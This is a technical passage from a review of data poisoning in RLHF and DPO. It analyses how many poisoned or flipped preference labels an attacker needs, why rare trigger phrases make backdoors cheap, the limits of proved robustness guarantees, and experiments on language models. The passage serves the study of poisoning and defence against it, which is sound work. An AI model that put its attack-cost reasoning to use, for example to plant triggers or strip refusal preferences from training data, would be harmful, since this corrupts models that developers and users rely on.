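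If no clean comparison involves the feature, the clean and target policies make identical predictions on all the clean data. Each clean comparison therefore contributes the same gradient as it did at the end of clean training, when the gradients from the data and the penalty balanced. The attacker only has to overcome the penalty on the new weight. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$, this takes 15 poisoned comparisons, the same as with an empty dataset, whether the developer has 10,000 clean comparisons or 10 million. With $\lambda=0.05$, it takes one.

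This derivation, like the previous one, goes beyond what Nika and colleagues prove, but it has a close parallel for ordinary classifiers and regression models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers clean data that never vary in some direction, and a single poisoned example that lies in that direction. It proves that, on all clean inputs, the best linear model trained with the poison behaves exactly like the one trained without it, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary inputs would see no change.

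A few relevant clean comparisons increase the number of poisoned ones the attacker must add. Suppose 20 clean comparisons involve the trigger feature, the two answers in each differ by 1 on that feature and on nothing else, and every label favours the harmless answer. The attacker then needs 141 poisoned comparisons instead of 15, or between six and seven more for each clean one. This gives developers some protection on topics they can anticipate, such as questions about a particular company. It is little help against a secret phrase, because the attacker can choose one that doesn't appear in the clean data.

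The upper bound in Theorem 4.2, which covers regularised RLHF with some tolerance, is particularly misleading. It has a term equal to $N$ divided by the fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of the clean data's covariance matrix. (The last line of the proof has $N^2$ in place of $N$.) That eigenvalue measures how well the clean comparisons cover the direction they cover least. If they leave a direction unused, the eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite, although this is where an attack can need the fewest poisoned comparisons. Reading the bound as the number an attack actually needs would therefore wrongly suggest that poor coverage protects the model.

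Experiments on supervised fine-tuning show the same pattern as the exception. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service on three quantities of clean data, the largest about a hundred times the smallest. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. The number depended more on the learning rate. With 1,000 training examples, reducing the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised it from 20 to 90. This is consistent with the linear account, in which the attacker mainly has to overcome the model's tendency to stay where it started. But these experiments trained a network without using comparisons, so they support the analogy more than the formula.

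The exception may also explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed far less poisoned data with a trigger than without one. An attack without a trigger has to counteract the clean comparisons on similar prompts, which an attack with a new trigger phrase largely avoids.

### Is DPO harder to steer?

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. Their Theorem 6.1 states that the minimum number of additions for DPO is at least $\kappa$ times the minimum for RLHF, where

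$$\kappa=\frac{\dfrac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2-N}{\left\lceil\dfrac{\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2+2N\|w^\dagger\|}{\xi}\right\rceil}.$$

The numerator of $\kappa$ comes from the lower bound for DPO, and the denominator is the upper bound for RLHF. If $\kappa$ is above 1, DPO is provably harder to poison. The theorem doesn't determine which method is harder to poison when $\kappa$ is below 1, and it cannot show that RLHF is harder, whatever the value of $\kappa$.

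To use the formula, we need the reward that produces the same policy as $\theta^\dagger$. The paper's appendix shows that this reward is $w^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ if both methods use the same features. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the target is 20 away from the reference policy, so the reward has length 2. With no clean data, no tolerance and $\lambda=1$, RLHF takes 15 poisoned comparisons, DPO takes about 1,440, and $\kappa$ is about 96.

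With 10,000 clean comparisons, the numerator is negative and the theorem is vacuous until the distance reaches 53. For $\kappa$ to exceed 1, the distance must be above about 2,020. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the target must be far from the reference policy or the clean dataset small, but argue that this isn't restrictive because targets often differ greatly from the reference in practice. At a distance of 2,020, however, the corresponding reward could separate two answers by as much as 404, far more than a preference dataset would normally support. If beta is 1 or more, $\kappa$ doesn't exceed 1 at any distance.

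Even without clean data, the advantage comes from the penalties. RLHF penalises the reward weights, while DPO penalises the change in policy parameters, which is $1/\beta$ times as large for the same policy. With the same $\lambda$, the DPO penalty is therefore $1/\beta^2$ times as strong, or 100 times when $\beta=0.1$. If we reduce the DPO penalty by that factor, the substitution $w=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ turns one loss into the other. The two methods then produce the same policy from any dataset, so every attack has the same effect on both.

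The same holds if neither method has a penalty and the comparisons determine finite weights. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues define it has no penalty. Theorem 6.1 is therefore better evidence that attackers must add more poisoned comparisons when the penalty is strong than it is evidence that DPO is more robust than RLHF. In the linear setting with matched penalties, the methods don't differ in any way an attacker could exploit.

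### Why experiments found DPO easier to poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 in most of their experiments, the value at which Theorem 6.1 gives DPO its large advantage in the example without clean data. They still managed to poison DPO with 0.5% of the data, compared with the 4% they cite for PPO. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments differ from the theory in almost every respect that affects how many poisoned comparisons are needed.

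Their attack appends a trigger to some existing prompts and flips the labels, so it adds no comparisons and removes some honest ones. Many policies would meet its goal of producing harmful answers of any kind, whereas the theorem requires a policy close to one particular target. The DPO loss they give also lacks the penalty that the theorem relies on. Since the trigger does not appear in the clean data, the attack falls under the exception where few poisoned comparisons are needed and the size of the clean dataset matters least.

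Nika and colleagues also assume that the second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for the poisoned reward, so in their analysis the attacker only has to corrupt the reward model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, that took only 0.5% of the data, a tenth of what was needed to corrupt the policy. The reward model was thus about as easy to corrupt as DPO, and RLHF's extra resistance seems to have come from the reinforcement learning stage, which the theory idealises. This can't explain the whole gap, because DPO needed about as much poison as PPO when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the comparisons at random.

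A model trained with DPO can also learn a preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned training raised the share of poisoned pairs on which the model preferred the attacker's answer from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. One explanation given in the paper is that DPO trains the model to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write it. A log-linear policy with known features limits this gap more, because the weights that rank the two answers also determine the probability of every other answer. To change what a real network writes, an attacker may have to add more comparisons than it takes to teach the preference.

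## How much harm can a corrupted fraction of labels do to any training method?

Developers rarely know what an attacker wants, so knowing how much poisoned data it takes to reach one particular target is of limited help. It is often easier for them to estimate how many labels came from people or systems they don't trust. Theorists therefore also study how much true reward the trained policy can lose, compared with a good policy, if an adversary controls a fraction alpha of the labels. Some loss is unavoidable with any training method and any amount of data. There are also upper limits on the loss, but for a model with thousands of features they are too high to be useful, even when alpha is 1%.

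### Corruption and noise

In Zhou and colleagues' definition of $\alpha$-corruption, the adversary inspects the finished dataset of $N$ comparisons and can relabel up to $\alpha N$ of them however it likes. Huber corruption is weaker because the adversary can't choose which comparisons to corrupt. Each label independently has probability $\alpha$ of being drawn from a distribution the adversary chose. Random flipping at a known rate is weaker still, because no adversary chooses the comparisons or their labels.

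A learner can correct for random flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do so with a loss called rDPO. Let $\ell(o)$ be the DPO loss on a comparison with the observed label, $\ell(-o)$ the loss with the opposite label, and $\rho$ the flip rate, which must be below one half. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(o)-\rho\,\ell(-o)}{1-2\rho}.$$

At a flip rate of 10%, the rDPO loss is 1.125 times the DPO loss on the observed label minus 0.125 times the loss on the opposite one. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the DPO loss on the true label, so the flips add no bias, only noise that averages out with more data. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the lost reward shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$ for log-linear policies. Zhou and colleagues later proved a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ for the same method. With a hundred times as much data, the first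 bound falls by a factor of about 3 and the second by a factor of 10. In tests with noisy preferences, including one on Llama-2-7b, rDPO did better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing, a heuristic that practitioners use.

The correction works only if the flips are spread evenly across the data. Suppose honest labellers prefer the cautious answer on one topic 88% of the time, and an adversary flips every label on that topic, lowering the figure to 12%. If the topic makes up 1% of the data, the overall flip rate is 1%. Correcting for that rate changes the 12% to 11%, which is slightly further in the attacker's direction. This may be why Fu and colleagues found that rDPO did so little against deliberate flips.

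### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose 1% of the comparisons concern drug doses, and the rest of the dataset has no bearing on them. In one world, labellers prefer the cautious answer to these prompts 88% of the time and nobody tampers with the data. In another, they prefer the blunt answer 88% of the time, and an adversary with an alpha of 1% flips every label in the group. The two worlds produce identical data, apart from chance, so any training method must treat them the same way.

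The 88% corresponds to a reward difference of 2. A policy that always gives the cautious answer loses nothing in the first world but loses 2 on every dose prompt in the second. A policy that gives each answer half the time loses 1 in both. No method can guarantee a loss below 1 on these prompts. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the adversary controls the same fraction of the larger dataset.

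The average unavoidable loss depends on how often people ask about doses. If 1% of prompts in use are about doses, as in training, the loss averages 0.01 per prompt. If a pharmacy deploys the model and 60% of its prompts are about doses, the average is 0.6, even though the data and the adversary are the same. A backdoor is an extreme case, because the attacker can type a rare trigger as often as they like.

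The adversary can attack a larger group by making both worlds look undecided. Moving a preference of 88% to an even split takes only 38% of the group's labels, so an alpha of 1% is enough for a group that makes up 2.6% of the data. For a smaller reward difference $\Delta$, the adversary has to change at most $\Delta/4$ of the group's labels. If the group makes up a share $q$ of the training data and a share $u$ of the prompts in use, the adversary can hide a difference of $\Delta = 4\alpha/q$, as long as rewards can differ that much. In one of the two worlds, every method then loses at least

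$$u\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2}=2\alpha\cdot\frac{u}{q}.$$

The unavoidable loss is thus twice alpha, multiplied by how much commoner the group is in use than in training.

The argument fails if the developer has information that isn't in the dataset. For example, a majority vote of eleven trustworthy labels on dose prompts would identify the right world more than 99.9% of the time. A developer might also be sure that their labellers don't want reckless medical advice. As with injected comparisons, such knowledge helps only on topics the developer can anticipate.

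### Rare answers and many features

Rare answers are as vulnerable as rare prompts. Suppose every comparison is about the same prompt, and the answers come from a reference policy that writes one particular answer with a small probability $p$. That answer appears in about $2p$ of the comparisons. Consider two cases, in which it is either better or worse than all the others by $\Delta$. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels can make these cases indistinguishable when $\Delta = 2\alpha/p$, so any method loses at least $\alpha/p$ in one of them. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $p$ is 5%, the loss is at least 0.2.

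If there are $d$ possible answers, each with its own feature, the rarest has probability at most $1/d$, so the unavoidable loss is at least $d\alpha$, until it reaches the limits of the reward scale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound of this form for learners that see numerical rewards instead of comparisons. For single-step tasks, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times $d\alpha$ on every problem with $d$ features (Theorem 3.1). This holds even if the learner chooses in advance how to collect the data and the adversary changes only rewards.

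The dependence on $d$ surprised people who knew the statistics of corrupted data, where good methods can estimate an average with an error that doesn't grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues explain that the learner here has to estimate many separate averages from one pool of data, and the adversary can concentrate all the corruption on the one with the fewest observations. They conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once $d$ reaches $1/\alpha$. With 4,096 features, this happens when $\alpha$ is 0.024%, or 64 labels in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's. In the worst case, learning about one answer doesn't help the learner judge the others, and real language models are presumably some way from that.

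### An upper limit on the harm

To guarantee anything, theorists have to assume that the data represent the relevant features well enough. The strongest such assumption is uniform coverage. Take the average of $v_iv_i^\top$ over the distribution that the comparisons come from, which is a $d\times d$ matrix, and let $\xi$ be its smallest eigenvalue. It measures how much the feature differences vary in the direction where they vary least, and uniform coverage means that $\xi$ is above zero. (Neither $\xi$ nor the $\gamma$ below has anything to do with the constant and the discount factor in Nika and colleagues' work.)

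Under this assumption, Zhou and colleagues prove a limit for ordinary logistic regression, with no defence added. As in the analysis of label flips, each changed label shifts the gradient by one feature difference. Zhou and colleagues take these to have length at most 1, so changing $\alpha N$ labels shifts the average gradient by at most alpha. The average loss has a curvature of at least about $\gamma\xi$ in every direction, where

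$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}$$

and $B$ is the greatest length that the true weight vector can have. The trained weights therefore move by at most about $\alpha/(\gamma\xi)$. A policy that simply picks the answers with the highest estimated reward loses at most twice the error in the weights. Together with the effect of chance in the honest labels, this gives

$$\text{loss}\;\le\; C\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma\xi}+\frac{1}{\gamma\xi}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

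with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is an unspecified constant.

The second term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the first doesn't contain $N$. If the adversary controls 1% of the labels, doubling the dataset doubles the number of false labels, and they shift the average gradient as much as before. If the adversary instead controls a fixed number $K$ of labels, alpha is $K/N$, and the corruption term shrinks even faster than the effect of chance. More data therefore reduces the harm from corruption if the new labels come from a trusted source, but not if the developer hires more annotators from the same pool, of whom 1% are malicious.

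The factor $1/\gamma$ grows roughly as $e^B$. It is about 5 when $B$ is 1, 150 when $B$ is 5, and 22,000 when $B$ is 10. This growth comes from the S-shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. If the true reward difference is 5, honest labellers choose the better answer 99.3% of the time. An adversary who changes 1% of the labels can reduce this to 98.3%, which lowers the estimated difference to 4.1. If the two answers are equally good, changing 1% of the labels moves the estimate only from 0 to 0.04.

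### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

Uniform coverage is a lot to ask, because the data must inform the learner about every direction in feature space, including those that no sensible policy would use. Zhou and colleagues also prove a guarantee for RLHF that needs less. It concerns the loss relative to any one policy that the developer would like to match, and the corruption term is proportional to

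$$\sqrt{dR}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\gamma}.$$

$R$ measures how well the data cover that one policy. In each direction, the feature differences between the policy's answers and those of a fixed reference policy vary by some amount, and so do the training comparisons. $R$ is the largest ratio of the first variation to the second over all directions.

Alpha appears under a square root because the proof now measures the typical error in the predicted reward differences on the training comparisons, instead of the error in the weights. This measure stays meaningful even if the data leave some directions almost unused. The false labels change a share alpha of the entries by 1, so the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt\alpha$. When alpha is 1%, that change is 10%, so the weaker assumption makes the bound considerably worse.

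This version of RLHF is pessimistic. The learner first finds the reward weights that are compatible with the data, allowing for chance and corruption. It then scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of those weights would give it, relative to the reference policy, and picks the policy with the best score. A policy that relies on rarely seen features scores poorly because some of the compatible weights give it a low reward. The data therefore only need to cover the policy that the learner is supposed to match. Developers usually leave this step out of RLHF, although the penalty for moving away from the reference policy also discourages unfamiliar answers.

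DPO has no such step either. It doesn't track uncertainty, so it can end up at a policy that looks good only because few comparisons tested it. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee for log-linear DPO therefore has to replace $R$ with the largest value that a similar ratio takes over all the policies the model could represent. This value is often much larger than $R$, and they cite a 2024 proof that standard DPO can't avoid some dependence of this kind.

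Pessimism requires an estimate of alpha. Zhang and colleagues use a two-answer example to show that this is unavoidable without full coverage. Suppose 1% of the observations concern answer A and all of them show a reward of 1, while answer B has an average reward of ½. The data may be clean, in which case A is better. Or A's true reward may be 0, and an adversary with an alpha of 1% has rewritten every observation of it. A method that learns the best answer from clean data must choose A in both cases, and it loses ½ in the second. A developer who wants protection must decide in advance how much corruption to assume, and may give up some performance if the data are clean. With uniform coverage, the learner doesn't need to know alpha.

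A direct method can also be pessimistic. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to DPO. The first, taken from an earlier method called χPO, replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the loss with $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This discourages the policy from giving answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The second replaces the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, so a single false label adds at most 1 to the loss.

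The resulting guarantee needs coverage of only one policy and isn't restricted to log-linear policies. It assumes that the class of policies contains the ideal one, that training finds the best member of the class, and that the adversary is the weaker, Huber kind. The corruption term is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha Q}$, where $Q$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over answers written by $\pi$, the policy to be matched. $Q$ is 1 for the reference policy, but it can be very large for language models. If a policy makes each token of its typical 100-token answers 10% more likely than the reference does, $Q$ is about 14,000.

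### An error in an earlier proof

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) gave the first guarantees of this kind. It allows the adversary to rewrite the answers as well as the labels, and it covers tasks with many steps. The method fits a reward to the comparisons that agree with it best, a form of trimming, and then uses an existing algorithm for reinforcement learning on corrupted data to look for a pessimistic policy.

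Mandal and colleagues' bound under uniform coverage is nearly proportional to $\alpha/\xi$. With coverage of only one policy, the loss grows as $\alpha^{1/4}$, which is 32% when $\alpha$ is 1%. This result is weak because the method can use the existing algorithm only to compute how much reward is attainable under a given set of weights, and must infer from many such values which way to adjust the weights. The number of queries grows as $d^5/\alpha^3$, or about $10^{24}$ for 4,096 features and an $\alpha$ of 1%. They also built an algorithm that supplies the direction of adjustment itself, which improves the dependence to $\sqrt\alpha$ under a different coverage condition. Zhou and colleagues get $\sqrt\alpha$ with a much simpler method, but only against an adversary who doesn't change the answers.

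Zhou and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2024 proof for uniform coverage. The proof needs a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, which is $1/(e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2})^2$ at a predicted reward difference $m$. This equals ¼ when $m$ is zero and falls towards zero as $m$ grows. The proof used $e^{u}+e^{-u}\ge2$ to conclude that the curvature is at least ¼, but that inequality shows it is at most ¼. Correcting the mistake adds a factor of $1/\gamma$ to the bound.

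In the version dated July 2026, the theorem and its proof contain an exponential factor of this kind, $e^{2L}$, where $L$ bounds the length of the features. The introduction and summary table still omit this factor. A reader who relied on the table would think that the guarantee does not weaken as the rewards get further apart.

### The guarantees in numbers

Take an alpha of 1%, a $B$ of 1 and the 4,096 features of LLaMA-2 7B. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix add up to the average squared length of the feature differences, which is at most 1, so the smallest can't exceed $1/4096$. Under uniform coverage, the corruption term in Zhou and colleagues' guarantee is then at least

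$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma\xi}\;\ge\;0.01\times5.09\times4096\;\approx\;208,$$

before multiplying by the constant. With features and weights no longer than 1, two answers can't differ in reward by more than 2. So the theorem guarantees that the policy loses no more than some number above 200, when it could never lose more than 2. To bring the term down to 2, alpha would have to be below 0.01%, or 25 labels in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's. Allowing feature differences of length 2, as the limit on the features strictly implies, changes 208 only to 195.

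These figures assume that the features vary equally in all directions. In a trained network they usually don't, which makes $\xi$ smaller and the guarantee worse. The pessimistic version is no better here, since its corruption term is about 33 if $R$ is 1. For *Square χPO*, with rewards between 0 and 1, the guaranteed loss falls below 1 only if $Q$ is less than about 1.8, so the policy to be matched must be very close to the reference.

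Training can still work when the guarantee is empty. When Pathmanathan and colleagues corrupted 0.5% of the comparisons at random, the model hardly changed. But no proof under the same assumptions could make the guarantee useful. With 4,096 features and an alpha of 1%, $d\alpha$ is 41, far beyond the range of the rewards, so on some problems of this size an adversary can cause a loss comparable to the whole reward scale whatever the learner does. A useful guarantee for a large model would have to assume more about the data, for example that a few well-covered directions determine most of the reward.

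### Which limits have proofs

Most of the proved lower bounds are for learners that see rewards. Besides Zhang and colleagues' theorem, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound proportional to $d$ times the total corruption, divided by the size of the dataset. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives another, in which the corrupted share is divided by a measure of coverage.

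Zhou and colleagues argue that Zhang and colleagues' bound carries over to comparisons, because a comparison contains no more information than the two rewards behind it. They outline this argument but don't write out a proof. They also conjecture that the factor $1/\xi$ in their guarantee is the best possible. The rare-answer example supports this conjecture, because its smallest relevant eigenvalue is about $2p$, which makes the unavoidable loss of $\alpha/p$ about $2\alpha/\xi$. Zhou and colleagues find the remaining factor, $1/\gamma$, in nearly all results on RLHF. They attribute it to the shape of the sigmoid but don't prove that it is necessary.

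The largest open gap arises without uniform coverage, where the lower bounds are proportional to alpha and the guarantees to its square root. At an alpha of 1%, these differ by a factor of 10. Zhang and colleagues left the same gap for observed rewards. In their simulations, the pessimism penalty that leads to the square-root guarantee was larger than necessary when coverage was good, and an alternative penalty proportional to alpha became far too large when coverage was poor. For the Huber adversary, Zhou and colleagues believe that a better analysis of *Square χPO* can prove a loss bound proportional to alpha.

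Corruption does more harm when it happens after labels have been made private. To protect annotators, a system can flip each label at random with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. The learner then scales the labels up by $c=(e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ to undo the flips on average, as in rDPO. If an adversary corrupts labels after the private flips, the learner scales up the false labels too, and the corruption term in Zhou and colleagues' bounds grows by the factor $c$, which is 2.2 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and 4.1 for 0.5. If the corruption comes before the flips, the term stays the same. They conjecture that this difference is real and not a by-product of the proof. In a small test with GPT2-large, 1,697 synthetic comparisons, an alpha of 10% and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the rDPO model beat its starting model 64.4% of the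 time when corruption came first and 58.6% when privacy came first. The test chose which labels to corrupt at random, so it didn't try a worst-case attack.

### Two effects of adding features

Kusaka and colleagues' Proposition 4 implies that adding features never reduces the number of flips an attacker needs to install a given reward. But it can only weaken the guarantee under uniform coverage, because the smallest eigenvalue $\xi$ never rises when the matrix gains a row and a column. In the earlier example with length differences of 1, 1, 1 and 3, adding a feature on which only the fourth pair differs raised the minimum number of flips from 1 to 2. It also reduced $\xi$ from 3, the average squared length difference, to 0.059, which makes the guarantee about 50 times weaker.

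The results are compatible because they concern attackers with different goals. Each new feature adds a constraint for an attacker who wants to induce one exact reward, but it gives an attacker who only wants to do damage another way to distort the reward. In the example, only one comparison provides information about the new feature, so whoever controls that comparison's label controls the feature's weight.

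A developer could keep $\xi$ high by using only a few features that vary widely in the data. But all of these guarantees assume that the model can represent the true reward or the ideal policy, which is less likely with fewer features. For example, a reward model that scores answers only by length has excellent coverage, but it would rate medical advice inaccurately even if no labels were corrupted.

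## Do the results hold when the whole neural network is trained?

Developers usually train the whole network, so its features change along with the weights on them, and the exact attack costs from the linear setting no longer apply. For reward models, one lower bound on the number of label flips an attack needs still holds, but it can be as low as zero. Experiments suggest that attacks planned as if the features were fixed still work on language models, though sometimes with much less effect.

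### What a label flip does to a network

In log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. Yang and colleagues show in an appendix that for any differentiable policy the shift is

$$f_i(\theta)=o_i\,\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

For a log-linear policy, the bracketed term is the difference between the two responses' features, which stays fixed during training. For a neural network, it depends on the current parameters, so a flipped preference label may move the model in one direction early in training and in another later. The same is true of neural reward models in RLHF.

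An attacker can still compute these vectors at the parameters they want training to reach, and choose flips that cancel the clean gradient there. This makes those parameters a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. But a neural network's loss can have many stationary points, and training may end at a different one.

A small reward model shows that training can move away from a target where the gradient is zero. Suppose the model multiplies the length difference between two answers by two trainable numbers, $u$ and $w$. An attacker who wants length to have no effect can aim at $u=w=0$. The gradient there is zero whatever the labels are, so the attacker's equation holds even if no labels are flipped. But if training starts at $u=w=1$ and every label favours the longer answer, both numbers grow, taking the model further from the target.

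The effect of a near miss also becomes harder to judge. With fixed features, flips that almost cancel the gradient produce almost the target policy. But a network's loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so an equally small leftover gradient could lead to a very different policy. The attacker's calculations would then require a lot of computation, because each flip vector has one entry per parameter, or about 7 billion for LLaMA-2 7B.

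### One equation instead of thousands

When training can change the features, several rewards may fit the labels equally well but score other answers differently. The starting point and the training algorithm determine which one the victim learns. Kusaka and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the target is among the best-fitting rewards, even if the victim's training would never reach it. This definition favours the attacker, so a defender can safely use a lower bound based on it.

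With fixed features, the attacker has to satisfy $d$ equations, one for each feature. The worst case for the defender is a network that has learned only one feature, the target reward itself. Theorem 6 states that, whatever features the network learns, the attack costs at least as much as the solution of

$$\min_z\ \|z\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i z_i=\sum_i m_i(q_i-p_i),\qquad -p\le z\le 1-p.$$

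As before, $p$ holds the clean labels, $z$ the attacker's changes and $q$ a set of labels that fits the target. The new quantity $m_i$ is the difference in target reward between the two answers in comparison $i$. (The last line of the proof has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

The single equation comes from rescaling the rewards. Any reward model with a linear last layer can multiply all its rewards by a constant. If the target reward minimises the loss, changing that constant slightly can't reduce the loss, and the equation states this condition. The bound therefore holds only if the reward model is trained to convergence without a penalty. A neural policy trained with DPO generally has no weight that rescales all its log-ratios, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

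The number of labels an attacker must flip can fall to zero. Suppose that 900 comparisons test helpfulness and 100 test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The answers in each comparison differ by 1 on the relevant feature and not at all on the other. Annotators choose the more helpful answer in 88% of the first group and the refusal in 88% of the second, so clean training gives both features a weight of about 2. An attacker wants to reduce the weight on refusal to zero and leave the weight on helpfulness unchanged. With fixed features, they must flip 38 of the 100 refusal labels. The single equation requires no flips, because the target reward has a margin of zero on every refusal comparison and already fits the other 900. A network whose only feature was helpfulness would learn the target from clean data.

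The number of flips needed doesn't always fall like this. To reverse the preference for refusals, the attacker needs 76 flips by either calculation. But the single equation would also be satisfied if the attacker left the refusal labels alone and corrected 76 of the 108 labels that favour the less helpful answer, which would do little to teach a real network to comply with dangerous requests.

Kusaka and colleagues consider the bound too conservative for practical use. Training may find a different solution or stop before it finds the best one, and features that collapse onto the target may not exist. Such features are also unlikely to arise, because a pretrained language model already distinguishes refusals from answers that comply, and it would have to lose this distinction while training on labels that reward it.

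A further reason, which they don't discuss, is that their equations ensure only that the victim can't reduce the loss by changing the last layer, but the victim trains the features too. In the example, a network that represents only helpfulness can reduce its loss by making that feature respond to refusals as well, so training would move away from the attacker's target. Theorem 6 is still a valid lower bound, but it doesn't show that an attack using little poisoned data exists. The same gap affects Proposition 5, which is meant to show that an attacker who knows the features that go with the target needs no more poisoned data when the features are trainable than when they are fixed.

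### Billions of features

Training the features adds conditions for the attacker to satisfy, since the gradient must now vanish for every weight in the network. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO on the assumption that training moves the network only slightly. Each comparison's margin then changes almost linearly with the parameters, and DPO becomes logistic regression again. The features are the gradient differences in Yang and colleagues' formula, frozen at the reference policy. A flip has a constant effect once more, and $d$ is the number of parameters. (The certificates for very wide classifiers in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* build on the same approximation.)

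Training the whole network leads to the opposite extreme from Theorem 6. LLaMA-2 7B has tens of thousands of parameters for every comparison in a dataset of 160,800. If the gradient differences are linearly independent, an attacker can't save any flips, as in the linear setting when features outnumber comparisons. But the network can then also fit any set of labels perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum, so the parameters keep moving and the resulting policy depends on when the developer stops training.

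Real networks probably fall in between, because similar comparisons have similar gradients. Sasaki and Sato also found that training concentrates on the comparisons that are hardest for the model to fit. When they trained GPT-2 models on 1,000 comparisons, the top 10% of comparisons accounted for about 11% of the total training weight at first and 40% to 44% after 1,000 passes. They didn't study poisoning, but a comparison whose false label contradicts many similar true ones is likely to be among the hardest to fit.

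### Fewer flips on real language models

Kusaka and colleagues tested their cost-minimisation tool on three language models. They started with Wang and colleagues' attack, which flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. They computed a smaller set of flips from each model's initial features, treating them as fixed, and then trained the entire model with DPO for three passes over the data, with a beta of 0.1. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels, with standard errors.

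| Dataset | Model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Longer by: original attack | Longer by: fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% ± 1 | 40% ± 1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% ± 2 | 29% ± 1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% ± 1 | 37% ± 1 |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% ± 2 | 27% ± 2 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% ± 36 | 87% ± 5 |
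| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% ± 55 | 127% ± 15 |

The saving increases with the number of comparisons per feature in all six cases, as the fixed-feature theory predicts. But the tool computes the saving before training begins, so this isn't evidence about trained networks. A third dataset had about 3,056 training comparisons, fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model, and the saving was zero.

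The smaller attack did not always have the same effect as the larger one. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the tool saved about 2,400 of 8,040 flips, but the attack lost half its effect. The Llama models' answers on HH-RLHF also became shorter on average, although the errors are too large to show a real difference. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the effect stayed about the same for two models and grew by half for Llama-2-13b. If the features had stayed fixed, the two attacks should have produced nearly the same policy, apart from rounding. A change in either direction suggests that flips which are equivalent for the last layer are not equivalent for the whole network.

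Kusaka and colleagues conclude that their tool remains effective in practice. Their results support this only in part, because they didn't report how well Wang and colleagues' method does with the same reduced number of flips. Flipping 3.5% of the labels with that method might have lengthened the answers just as much.

### Random errors in neural training

Most other recent theory on non-linear preference learning concerns random errors. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, reduce DPO to one prompt with two answers and follow the gap between the answers' log-probabilities. With clean labels, the gap grows forever, roughly as the logarithm of training time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, it settles at

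$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 29 for 5% wrong labels and a beta of 0.1. They report an error of 8% when they tested the predictions about noise on language models, after fitting one constant to training on clean data.

The formula assumes that true and false labels for the same pair average out. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large network can memorise the false labels. The labels then average out only if the network treats similar comparisons alike.

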